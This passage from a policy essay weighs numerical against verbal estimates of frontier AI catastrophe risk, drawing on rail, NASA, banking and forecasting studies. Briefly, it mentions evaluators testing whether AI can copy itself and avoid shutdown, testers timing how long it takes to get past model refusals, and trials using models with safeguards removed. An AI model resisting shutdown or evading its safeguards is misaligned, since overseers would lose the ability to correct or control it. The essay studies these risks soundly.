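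The safeguards the model needs depend heavily on how often its help leads to a major attack. The developer doesn't know this rate, so a numerical estimate would fail the rail rule on accuracy. The developer could instead estimate the risk in words, by explaining what would stop an attacker at each stage and why those barriers should hold.

If a railway proposer can't show by codes, comparison or calculation that a hazard is acceptable, it has to add safeguards until it can. A regulator that applied the same rule to AI would put the burden of proof on the developer.

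### "No worse than models already released"

A developer might argue that its model should be allowed because it is no more dangerous than models already on the market. This comparison doesn't require an estimate of the absolute risk, but it could let the total risk rise.

One is gradual drift. If each model is 20% more dangerous than the last and the tests can't detect so small a difference, the tenth successor will be about six times as dangerous as the original. In the running example, the drift could be much faster. A model that gives enough help once in 10 million attempts will almost certainly pass 10,000 tests. One that does so once in 100,000 attempts is 100 times as dangerous but still has about a 90% chance of passing them all.

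Total risk can also grow with the number of models. If each model leads to a billion-dollar attack once every 100 years, 20 such models would together lead to one every five years. This assumes that each model brings additional attacks. The total might hardly change if attackers only switched from one model to another, or if developers withdrew old models when they released new ones, though nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

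A single careless release could also lower the standard for everyone, as with the company frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors.

The rail rules partly protect against these problems. A reference system must still qualify for approval, so a proposer can't use an outdated and dangerous system as its benchmark. When a company decides whether a change is significant, it must also count recent safety-related changes that it judged too small for the full process. ORR forbids companies from splitting a significant change into smaller ones to avoid that process.

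An AI regulator could likewise require developers to compare each model with the last one that went through a full assessment, not just with its immediate predecessor. Developers would then easily notice a sixfold increase in success on hacking tasks, but they might still miss a sixfold increase in how often the safeguards fail, since even a hundredfold increase can go undetected in 10,000 tests. To limit the combined risk from many models, the regulator would also need to examine the whole market, which no single developer can do.

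Comparison also needs a first model that somebody has judged acceptably safe. Railways can use systems that an authority approved and that have carried passengers for years. The frontier AI rules in the EU, California, New York and Illinois don't require a regulator to approve a model before its release, so a model's presence on the market shows only that its developer was willing to release it.

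## Whether numbers make developers and regulators answerable

Advocates of probability estimates expect numbers to help outsiders hold AI developers to account, and experiments on how people read words such as "unlikely" support this view. But NASA, the chemical industry and banks had numbers, and often nobody could use them to hold anyone to account.

### What readers make of "very unlikely"

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives this as an example of the harm vague wording can do.

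Defining the words in advance helps less than one might expect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and say what probability its authors had in mind. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%.

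The volunteers gave a best guess of what each term meant, along with the lowest and highest values they thought the authors might mean. Some could open a table of the official meanings whenever they wanted. For the four main terms, only 13.5% of this group's ranges fell entirely within the official one, compared with 6.1% among volunteers without the table. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median reading of both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33%. When the official range appeared beside each term, the medians fell to 24% and 17%, but 41% of best guesses were still outside the official range, compared with 53% without the numbers.

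Part of the confusion may come from the wording of the sentences. The experimenters had turned several of them into double negatives, for example that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent. But Budescu (2016) reports that readers in a later study also placed the terms closer to 50% than the authors had intended, and that printing numbers next to the words again helped.

The IPCC's vocabulary is also too coarse at low probabilities for a safety regulator. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it applies equally to one chance in 200 and one in a billion. Aviation regulators can use "extremely improbable" for a much smaller risk only because their guidance defines the term numerically.

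### What rounding throws away

A critic could still doubt that a developer's judgment is accurate enough for a number to add anything. Friedman and colleagues tested that doubt on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower is better. They then rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category, as though the forecaster had used words, and scored it again:

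| Forecasts rounded into | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, best 2% of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three ("low", "moderate", "high") | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two ("likely" or not) | 31.4% | 562% |

The figures for the best forecasters are so large partly because their errors were so small to begin with. If someone gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7% raises the score to 0.0049, which is about twelve times worse but still very good.

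The study provides less evidence about catastrophes, whose probabilities all fall in the lowest of the seven categories, zero to 14%. Within that category, rounding made ordinary forecasters slightly less accurate on average but slightly more accurate at the median, and it improved their scores under another common scoring rule. People also made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed. There is therefore good evidence that three verbal categories lose information about ordinary events, but weak evidence that a developer can tell a yearly chance of one in 1,000 from one in a million.

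*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, reports experiments with national security professionals. Those who received numerical probabilities became more cautious about risky actions. But when the professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the poorer estimators.

### Grids of words

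Companies often combine a word for likelihood with a word for severity in a risk matrix, a grid in which each cell has a rating such as "medium". The EU's Code of Practice accepts this kind of pairing. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such a grid can rank hazards in the wrong order.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One loses an ounce five times an hour, and the other loses ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably happen often enough for the top frequency category, so the second gets the higher risk rating because each spill is bigger. But the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much. A manager might have good reason to worry more about a single large spill, but the matrix ranks it higher only because it ignores the difference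 in frequency.

Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when the severe hazards are the rare ones, which is common because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in data on twelve infections that patients could catch from donated blood. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But they found a "medium" risk that was smaller than a "low" one only after adding made-up infections. They would use the matrix as one source of information but not let it determine the decision.

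### The space shuttle

The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 flights, while its managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

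Challenger's last flight was the shuttle programme's 25th. The 24 successful flights before it could not settle the argument about the risk of losing a shuttle, because a programme with a one-in-100 chance of loss on each flight would complete 24 flights without a loss 79% of the time.

NASA had better evidence, but its managers dismissed it. The officer responsible for launch safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters. Feynman thought one failure in 50 was a reasonable estimate for mature rockets, and that special care might improve this to one in 100. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes a similar episode, in which a study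 found that boosters had failed in about one launch in 40 and NASA decided to assume one in 1,000 or fewer.

The clearest warning came from the rubber seals in the boosters, which hot gas had eroded on several flights although their designers expected no erosion. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a bridge's beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. NASA's prediction of no erosion had therefore proved wrong before anyone died.

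Officials also changed what counted as a failure. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked engine turbine blade as a failure. NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no shuttle engine had failed.

NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to calculate how dangerous the early flights had been. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports a one-in-12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights but had fallen almost tenfold by the end of the programme, mostly after accidents had exposed the main dangers. These figures were also calculated, and with hindsight, but they fit the loss of two shuttles in 135 flights far better than the managers'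 figure does.

So the engineers were much closer than the managers, though probably still too optimistic. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that even a careful risk assessment made just before the Challenger flight would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about five, because it would have missed dangers that only the accidents revealed. If the true risk was one in ten, the estimate would have been one in 50. That is a serious error, but one in 50 is still 2,000 times the managers' figure.

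The one-in-100,000 figure did harm because the people who wanted to launch could choose it themselves and faced no penalty for ignoring the rocket data. After the accident, the National Research Council appointed a committee to audit NASA's risk assessments and report directly to the agency's head, so the managers responsible for the launches no longer did the checking.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

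Estimates can differ widely even when nobody wants a particular answer. Around the year 2000, in a European project called ASSURANCE, seven teams each analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the results. The teams' estimated frequencies for some accidents differed by several orders of magnitude, and their estimates of the consequences also varied widely.

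If a rule sets a limit, a plant whose estimates vary this much could pass or fail depending on which team the owner hires. An owner who knows the teams' habits can get a passing estimate by choosing the right team, without asking anyone to lie.

The teams that used probabilities did largely agree on which accidents mattered most, while those that looked only at consequences ranked the accidents very differently. The Reactor Safety Study's ranking of accidents had likewise proved more useful than its estimate of total risk, which the NRC disowned.

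The ASSURANCE organisers could also find out why the totals differed, because the teams shared their assumptions and data. They divided the calculations into small parts, set the teams the same short problems and compared the answers. A regulator who received only the seven totals could have done no more than average them or pick one.

### Why bank regulators gave up on internal models

Banks must hold capital, money from shareholders that can absorb losses, against operational risks such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. In 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, allowed large banks to calculate this capital with their own models. Each bank had to estimate the loss that it had only a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding in a year. No bank has 1,000 years of relevant records, so the estimate depended heavily on how the bank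 extrapolated from smaller losses, and a lower estimate let it hold less capital.

The Committee proposed withdrawing these models in 2016 and confirmed the decision in 2017. It said the models were too complex and banks' methods varied so much that nobody could properly compare the results, which had weakened confidence in the capital figures banks reported. It replaced them with a standard formula based on a bank's income and its losses over the past ten years, although national regulators may leave out the losses.

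The Committee kept a numerical requirement but chose a cruder number that a supervisor can recalculate from a bank's accounts and loss records. The drawback is that two banks with the same income and past losses must hold the same capital, even if one has much better protection against fraud.

Banks' trading-loss models were easier to check. Under rules from 1996, a bank estimated each day the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Supervisors counted how often the actual loss was larger. Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should have two or three of these exceptions. Five or more could raise the bank's capital requirement, and ten or more normally raised it by a third. An accurate model would have ten or more only about three times in 10,000.

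A bad trading model could therefore cost a bank money within a year. But these counts tested predictions about fairly ordinary bad days, not about a crash. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, some banks had dozens of exceptions in a year, and by then the losses had happened.

### Predictions that somebody can score

A developer's estimate of catastrophe is more like the operational risk figure than the daily trading figure. A few years without an attack can't refute a claim that the yearly chance is one in a million, and they don't support it much either. If a critic puts the yearly chance at one in 100, someone who initially found the two claims equally plausible should, after ten years without an attack, give the developer's claim only about a 52.5% chance of being the right one.

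Someone who wants to score the developer has to use predictions that can fail within months and without a disaster. In the running example, the developer might make these before release (the figures are invented):

| Prediction for the first six months | 90% range | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that skilled outside testers need to get past the model's refusals | 20 to 80 | The testers |
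| Accounts closed for attempting serious cyberattacks | 100 to 400 | An auditor with access to the records |
| Practice attackers whom staff catch within a day | 85% to 97% | The regulator's own team |
| Attacks costing over $10 million in which investigators find that the model helped | 0 to 2 | Insurers and police |

The developer and the regulator would first have to agree on definitions, including what counts as a "serious" cyberattack. Otherwise, the developer could do what NASA did with its cracked blades. Budescu and colleagues similarly advise scientists to attach probabilities mainly to precisely defined events.

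A single miss means little, because the truth should fall outside one 90% range in ten. Over 40 predictions, a regulator should expect about four misses. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the truth and the predictions were independent, ten or more misses would occur only about once in 200 times. The predictions wouldn't be fully independent, though, since one new method of attack could make several of them wrong at once. Ten misses would therefore justify an investigation but not prove that the developer had been careless.

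The developer could avoid misses by giving very wide ranges. Statisticians discourage this with a score that adds a penalty for a miss to the width of the range, and a lower score is better. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the true number to the nearest end of the range. If the developer predicts 100 to 400 closed accounts and the true number is 450, the score is 300 + 20 × 50, or 1,300. A range of zero to 1,500 would have contained the true number but scored worse, at 1,500.

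A developer with excellent scores might still be wrong about the last step, from the model's help to a billion-dollar loss, because none of these predictions test that step directly. Benjamin and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for new technologies, a margin based on how far earlier estimates fell short. They found that the total risk in the early years was about three times the known risk for the Atlas rocket and about ten times for a family of Soviet rockets. For the shuttle before Challenger, the figure was five. With that margin, a designer with a target of one in 10,000 would need a calculated risk of one in 50,000. Frontier AI has no comparable record for choosing a margin, so a regulator would have to borrow one from another industry or guess.

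### The cost of writing down a high figure

People who expect to be punished for an honest estimate may decide not to make one. Jones writes that during the Apollo programme, a NASA analysis put the chance of success below 5%. The agency's head feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Jones, who works at NASA, blames this decision for the dangers later built into the shuttle, including the lack of an escape system. Pressure to cut costs probably mattered too, as Jones acknowledges. Apollo later landed astronauts on the Moon in six of seven attempts. The estimate was either far too pessimistic or, as Jones believes, out of date because people who knew the danger had taken extraordinary care, and the public could not have told which from the figure alone.

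A written probability can also be used against a company in a lawsuit. Under a well-known American test from 1947, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If a developer writes that a billion-dollar attack has a 1% chance each year, the expected loss is $10 million a year. A victim's lawyer can then argue that the developer should have paid for any safeguard that would have prevented the attack for less than that. Without a written figure, the lawyer would have to establish the probability some other way.

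Juries can react strongly to such documents. In 1973 a General Motors engineer estimated in a memo that deaths in fuel fires cost the company $2.40 for each of its cars on the road. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had seen the memo awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet. The judge cut the award to about $1.2 billion. The crash and the injuries also mattered, so nobody can say how much the memo added to the award.

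A legislature that wants honest estimates has to outweigh this incentive. If a developer honestly estimates a 1% chance of an attack each year, and having that estimate on record would add $500 million to the damages after an attack, writing it down has an expected cost of $5 million a year. The maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million, and a developer that understated its estimate would pay it only if someone could prove the understatement. But lawsuits can also encourage honesty. If a company tells the regulator "one in 100,000" while its engineers write "one in 100" to each other, the engineers' messages help a victim's lawyer more than an honest report would have.

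Fining developers for high estimates would make the problem worse, because they would report lower ones. A legislature could instead punish them for hiding assumptions, leaving out their own staff's dissenting figures, or failing to revise an estimate after their predictions had gone wrong. Repeated misses could automatically lead to stricter safeguards, much as repeated exceptions raised a bank's capital requirement. An independent reviewer would have to check all this and, given the experience of ASSURANCE, should concentrate on the developer's assumptions and not just produce a rival total.

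Regulators also become easier to question when they have written down a number. The Federal Aviation Administration let the 737 MAX keep flying despite estimating that it would have about 15 more fatal crashes. In 2019 members of Congress could cite that estimate and ask the agency why. They would have had far less to ask about if officials had recorded only that the risk was "acceptable in the short term".

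Legislatures can also protect the people who make an estimate. To receive certain federal safety money, American states must survey their roads for dangerous places, and they feared that the surveys would help people sue them. In 1987 Congress barred these surveys as evidence in lawsuits over accidents at the places they mention. Congress also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of suits for damages, although the Board publishes them. A developer's estimate could likewise be public but inadmissible. Victims would then lose evidence that might have won their case, so a legislature might limit the protection to estimates that the developer filed before the harm and kept up to date.

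## How well experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe

A legislature can reward honest estimates and protect the people who make them, but this won't help much if nobody can estimate the risk well. Since 2022, researchers have asked hundreds of specialists and skilled forecasters for the probability of an AI catastrophe, or of steps that could lead to one. The researchers can't yet check the catastrophe estimates against events, but they have checked some of the estimates for the steps.

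### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology and other risks. The rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurately forecasting events up to about two years ahead.

Specialists and superforecasters first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams from their own group, typically spending dozens of hours in all, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Later, the two groups tried to persuade each other. The organisers couldn't reward accuracy on questions about 2100, because no one will know the answers for decades. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already identified this slow feedback as a problem for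 forecasting tournaments. The organisers instead offered bonuses for writing persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would say. However, someone can accurately predict other people's opinions even when those opinions are wrong.

| Event by 2100 | Median specialist | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
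| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI specialists) | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Four months of discussion hardly changed their disagreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this lack of change puzzling if participants weighed the evidence carefully, but less so if they looked for support for what they already believed. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, when events could prove them wrong. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

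The specialists may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters.

The wording of a question can also change the answer. When the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, the median answer was about a million times lower. The examples given with the odds question included very unlikely events, which may have caused part of the drop. Nobody ran the same test on the specialists or superforecasters, who had more practice with probabilities and would probably have been less affected. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates for extinction caused by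 AI.

### A longer argument between fewer people

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

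The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% over eight weeks, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

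The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might bring them closer together. One of the best candidates was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Once the answer was known, the expected gap between a typical pair of opponents would fall from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The two groups agreed about more than these figures suggest. Both thought there was roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. They disagreed mainly about timing. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Asking only about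 the years before 2100 makes this disagreement about timing look like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous at all.

One sceptic thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of most people dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. People who share that view could agree on a precaution without agreeing on the probability. But a regulator enforcing a 1% limit would have to settle the probability first, because the two groups' estimates fall on opposite sides of that limit.

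### What happened to the short-range forecasts

The tournament also asked about nearer events, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. AI improved faster than most participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| What AI achieved | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
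| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on these four questions, but across all the questions with known answers, specialists working in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The four questions therefore give little reason to trust the specialists more on extinction. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. In 2024, for example, machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million.

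Individual participants' forecasts were no more accurate than assuming either that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. These assumptions did well partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than assuming that trends would continue.

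The institute also compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with how worried they were about the long term, and the correlations were all close to zero. On this evidence, a regulator can't use short-range records to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

### AI and a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, covers a narrower, nearer-term risk. It reports how likely 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters thought it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to the institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled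 biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*.

The researchers asked how the estimate would change if AI reached certain abilities:

| Assumption | Median specialist's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent users from bypassing safeguards, and sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

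The estimates in the middle two rows are hard to reconcile. Enabling half of all non-experts to make influenza virus sounds far more dangerous than passing a test, yet its estimate is slightly lower. Participants may have thought that an AI able to pass the test would have many other abilities too, but small differences between these figures deserve little weight. The larger fall from 1.25% to 0.4% may help a government choose safeguards, although that fall is forecast, not measured.

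Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top-performing group by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the specialists' answers imply that their estimate should then have risen to 1.5%. But someone who had expected AI to pass the test in 2032 might conclude either that progress was dangerously fast or that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

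A later survey suggests that many forecasters drew the less alarming conclusion. Its 77 participants, including biosecurity specialists and virologists, still gave a median estimate of 0.3% for a similar epidemic in 2028, even though o3 had already matched the virologists on the test. The two surveys had different participants and defined the epidemic differently, so the comparison is rough. Even so, the later estimate gives little support to a regulator who had planned to treat the risk as five times higher once AI passed the test.

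### Measuring one step in the laboratory

The later survey accompanied a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. The trial tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. The other steps in causing an epidemic include finding people who want to cause one, obtaining materials and releasing the virus.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial run by the non-profit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices tried to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus commonly used in gene therapy. They had the materials but few instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

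About five people (6.6%) in the internet-only group completed all three tasks, compared with about four (5.2%) in the group that also had AI. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by nearly four-fifths to almost tripling it. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold improvement, but it can't rule out a doubling. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would need about 640 participants.

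The median forecaster had expected 12% of novices to succeed without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closer, predicting 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. The virologists may have overestimated how much a novice can do in eight weeks, although only 17 of them forecast.

These errors and those in the 2025 study run in opposite directions. Forecasters expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a written virology test, and they overestimated how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory. In a longer calculation, two such errors could cancel each other, so the final figure might look right even though the reasoning was wrong. Correcting only one of them could then make the figure badly wrong.

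Learning the trial's results modestly changed forecasters' estimates of the overall risk of a major epidemic. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the original estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues report that this range became much narrower after participants saw the results and each other's forecasts, though some of the narrowing may have come from participants copying the group.

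Forecasters also said that if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic would be 0.7%. They expected a fivefold increase in novices' success to roughly double the total risk. The smaller rise in total risk makes sense because their definition of a human-caused epidemic also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists.

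The trial doesn't rule out that later models could help novices more. If novices failed because the 2025 models gave confusing instructions or couldn't diagnose mistakes, a better model might remove that obstacle. After seeing the results, forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, but they had been wrong about the first trial. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with newer models, and even then the results may arrive late. Hong and colleagues published theirs about half a year after the trial, when developers were already offering newer models.

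### SaferAI's estimates for cyberattacks

SaferAI has gone further in estimating the total, with a method that combines the steps of an attack to estimate yearly damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, including ransomware and attacks meant to disrupt infrastructure. A specialist reviewed each scenario's estimates for attackers without AI.

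Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how much AI would change each step in one scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers had language models play the part of experts, and a human specialist looked for implausible answers.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI models available at the time than without AI. It rose significantly further when the researchers assumed that AI could reliably solve every task in the two hacking benchmarks they used. AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code and causing the final damage. It did not consistently help either unskilled or skilled attackers more, so a regulator could not assume that limiting the help AI gives beginners would deal with most of the danger.

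Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The specialists differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Suppose one specialist expects 20 attackers, a 40% chance of success and $2 million in damage per attack, while another expects 200 attackers, a 50% chance and $10 million. They nearly agree on the probability, but their estimates of total damage differ by a factor of more than 60.

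Disagreement about AI's effect also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models, which matter most to a regulator worried about catastrophe. Language models gave lower totals than the human specialists and expressed less uncertainty, and both gaps widened for more capable AI. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth, but replacing the specialists with language models would have made AI look safer and the estimates more certain.

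It might be better to describe an AI model to specialists and ask them to estimate the yearly damage directly. They could then allow for effects that a fixed calculation leaves out. Profitable attacks attract more criminals, heavy losses lead companies to improve their defences, and a government may step in if the damage becomes severe. If specialists agree on every small step but disagree about the total, they probably disagree about how to combine the steps, and a calculation designed by somebody else will hide that disagreement.

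SaferAI's researchers reply that specialists find narrow questions easier, and that people asked one broad question may each imagine a different attack. Some studies from the 1980s and 1990s favour dividing a broad question into narrow ones, but SaferAI has not yet compared the two approaches on its own scenarios. A regulator could ask for an estimate from each approach and investigate when they differ widely.

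Later work has not settled the matter. Anterola and colleagues themselves chose many of the inputs to their Mythos Preview estimate, so the estimate doesn't test SaferAI's method. Jackson and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that there was still no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Without that consensus, the EU Code of Practice's requirement for "state-of-the-art" methods is hard to enforce.

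### Stories for insurers to price

*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and his co-authors, proposes a different way to produce estimates. One team writes detailed accounts of possible disasters, and insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers then summarise the results, and the process starts again. Each round should describe and price some disasters that nobody had imagined before.

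Their model is a US government exercise in which insurers estimate their losses from a hypothetical terrorist attack. One scenario is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario specifies the amount of explosive, the wind and the neighbourhoods affected, so an insurer can look up which of its customers are in the area.

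In the simplest version of the mathematics, disasters happen at random at a steady average rate, and the expected yearly loss is that rate multiplied by the average cost. Suppose that past AI incidents suggest a loss of $200 million a year. The writers then describe two new kinds of disaster that don't overlap:

| Kind of disaster | Yearly chance | Cost | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those already seen | Frequent | Varies | $200 million |
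| First new scenario | 1 in 50 | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Second new scenario | 1 in 200 | $40 billion | $200 million |

In this invented example, an analyst who relied only on past incidents would miss two-thirds of the total. But if the underwriters thought the second scenario was one-tenth as likely, the total would fall from $600 million to $420 million, and nobody could tell from past events which figure was better.

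Carpenter and his co-authors want the writers and underwriters to work independently. Writers who had to defend a probability might leave out their strangest ideas, and underwriters who had written a story might believe it too readily. People often find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and his co-authors also expect detail to restrain exaggerated fears, because implausible steps are easier to notice when they are written down.

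*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government run a similar exercise for the most severe AI risks. In the Atlanta scenario, insurers estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off, but not how likely that is. An AI version would be most reliable if it also covered only losses. In the running example, insurers could estimate whether a particular attack on a payment company would cost more than $1 billion, but they would have much less evidence for how often a model's help would lead to such an attack. They also wouldn't lose money by underestimating that chance in a government questionnaire, as they would if they were selling cover.

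### Why public estimates can't be averaged

Many people have published an overall probability that AI will end in disaster. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put his personal estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*. He considered current models low-risk.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects earlier estimates from AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and a survey of AI researchers. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

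| Source | Outcome | Time limit | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction | A decade | More than 10% |
| Harvard audience after the event, 2026 | Extinction or severe loss of human power, if AI development is unimpeded | None stated | 70% (median) |
| Amodei | Something goes "catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilisation | None stated | 10–25% |
| Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None stated | 20% |
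| Researchers at leading AI conferences, 2023 | An "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at all tasks | None stated | 38% of respondents said at least 10% |

Averaging these figures would not give a meaningful probability, because they concern different events. A catastrophe could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction. The period each figure covers matters just as much. A constant 10% chance of extinction per decade would mean a chance of more than 50% by 2100, though Hubinger did not say the risk would stay constant.

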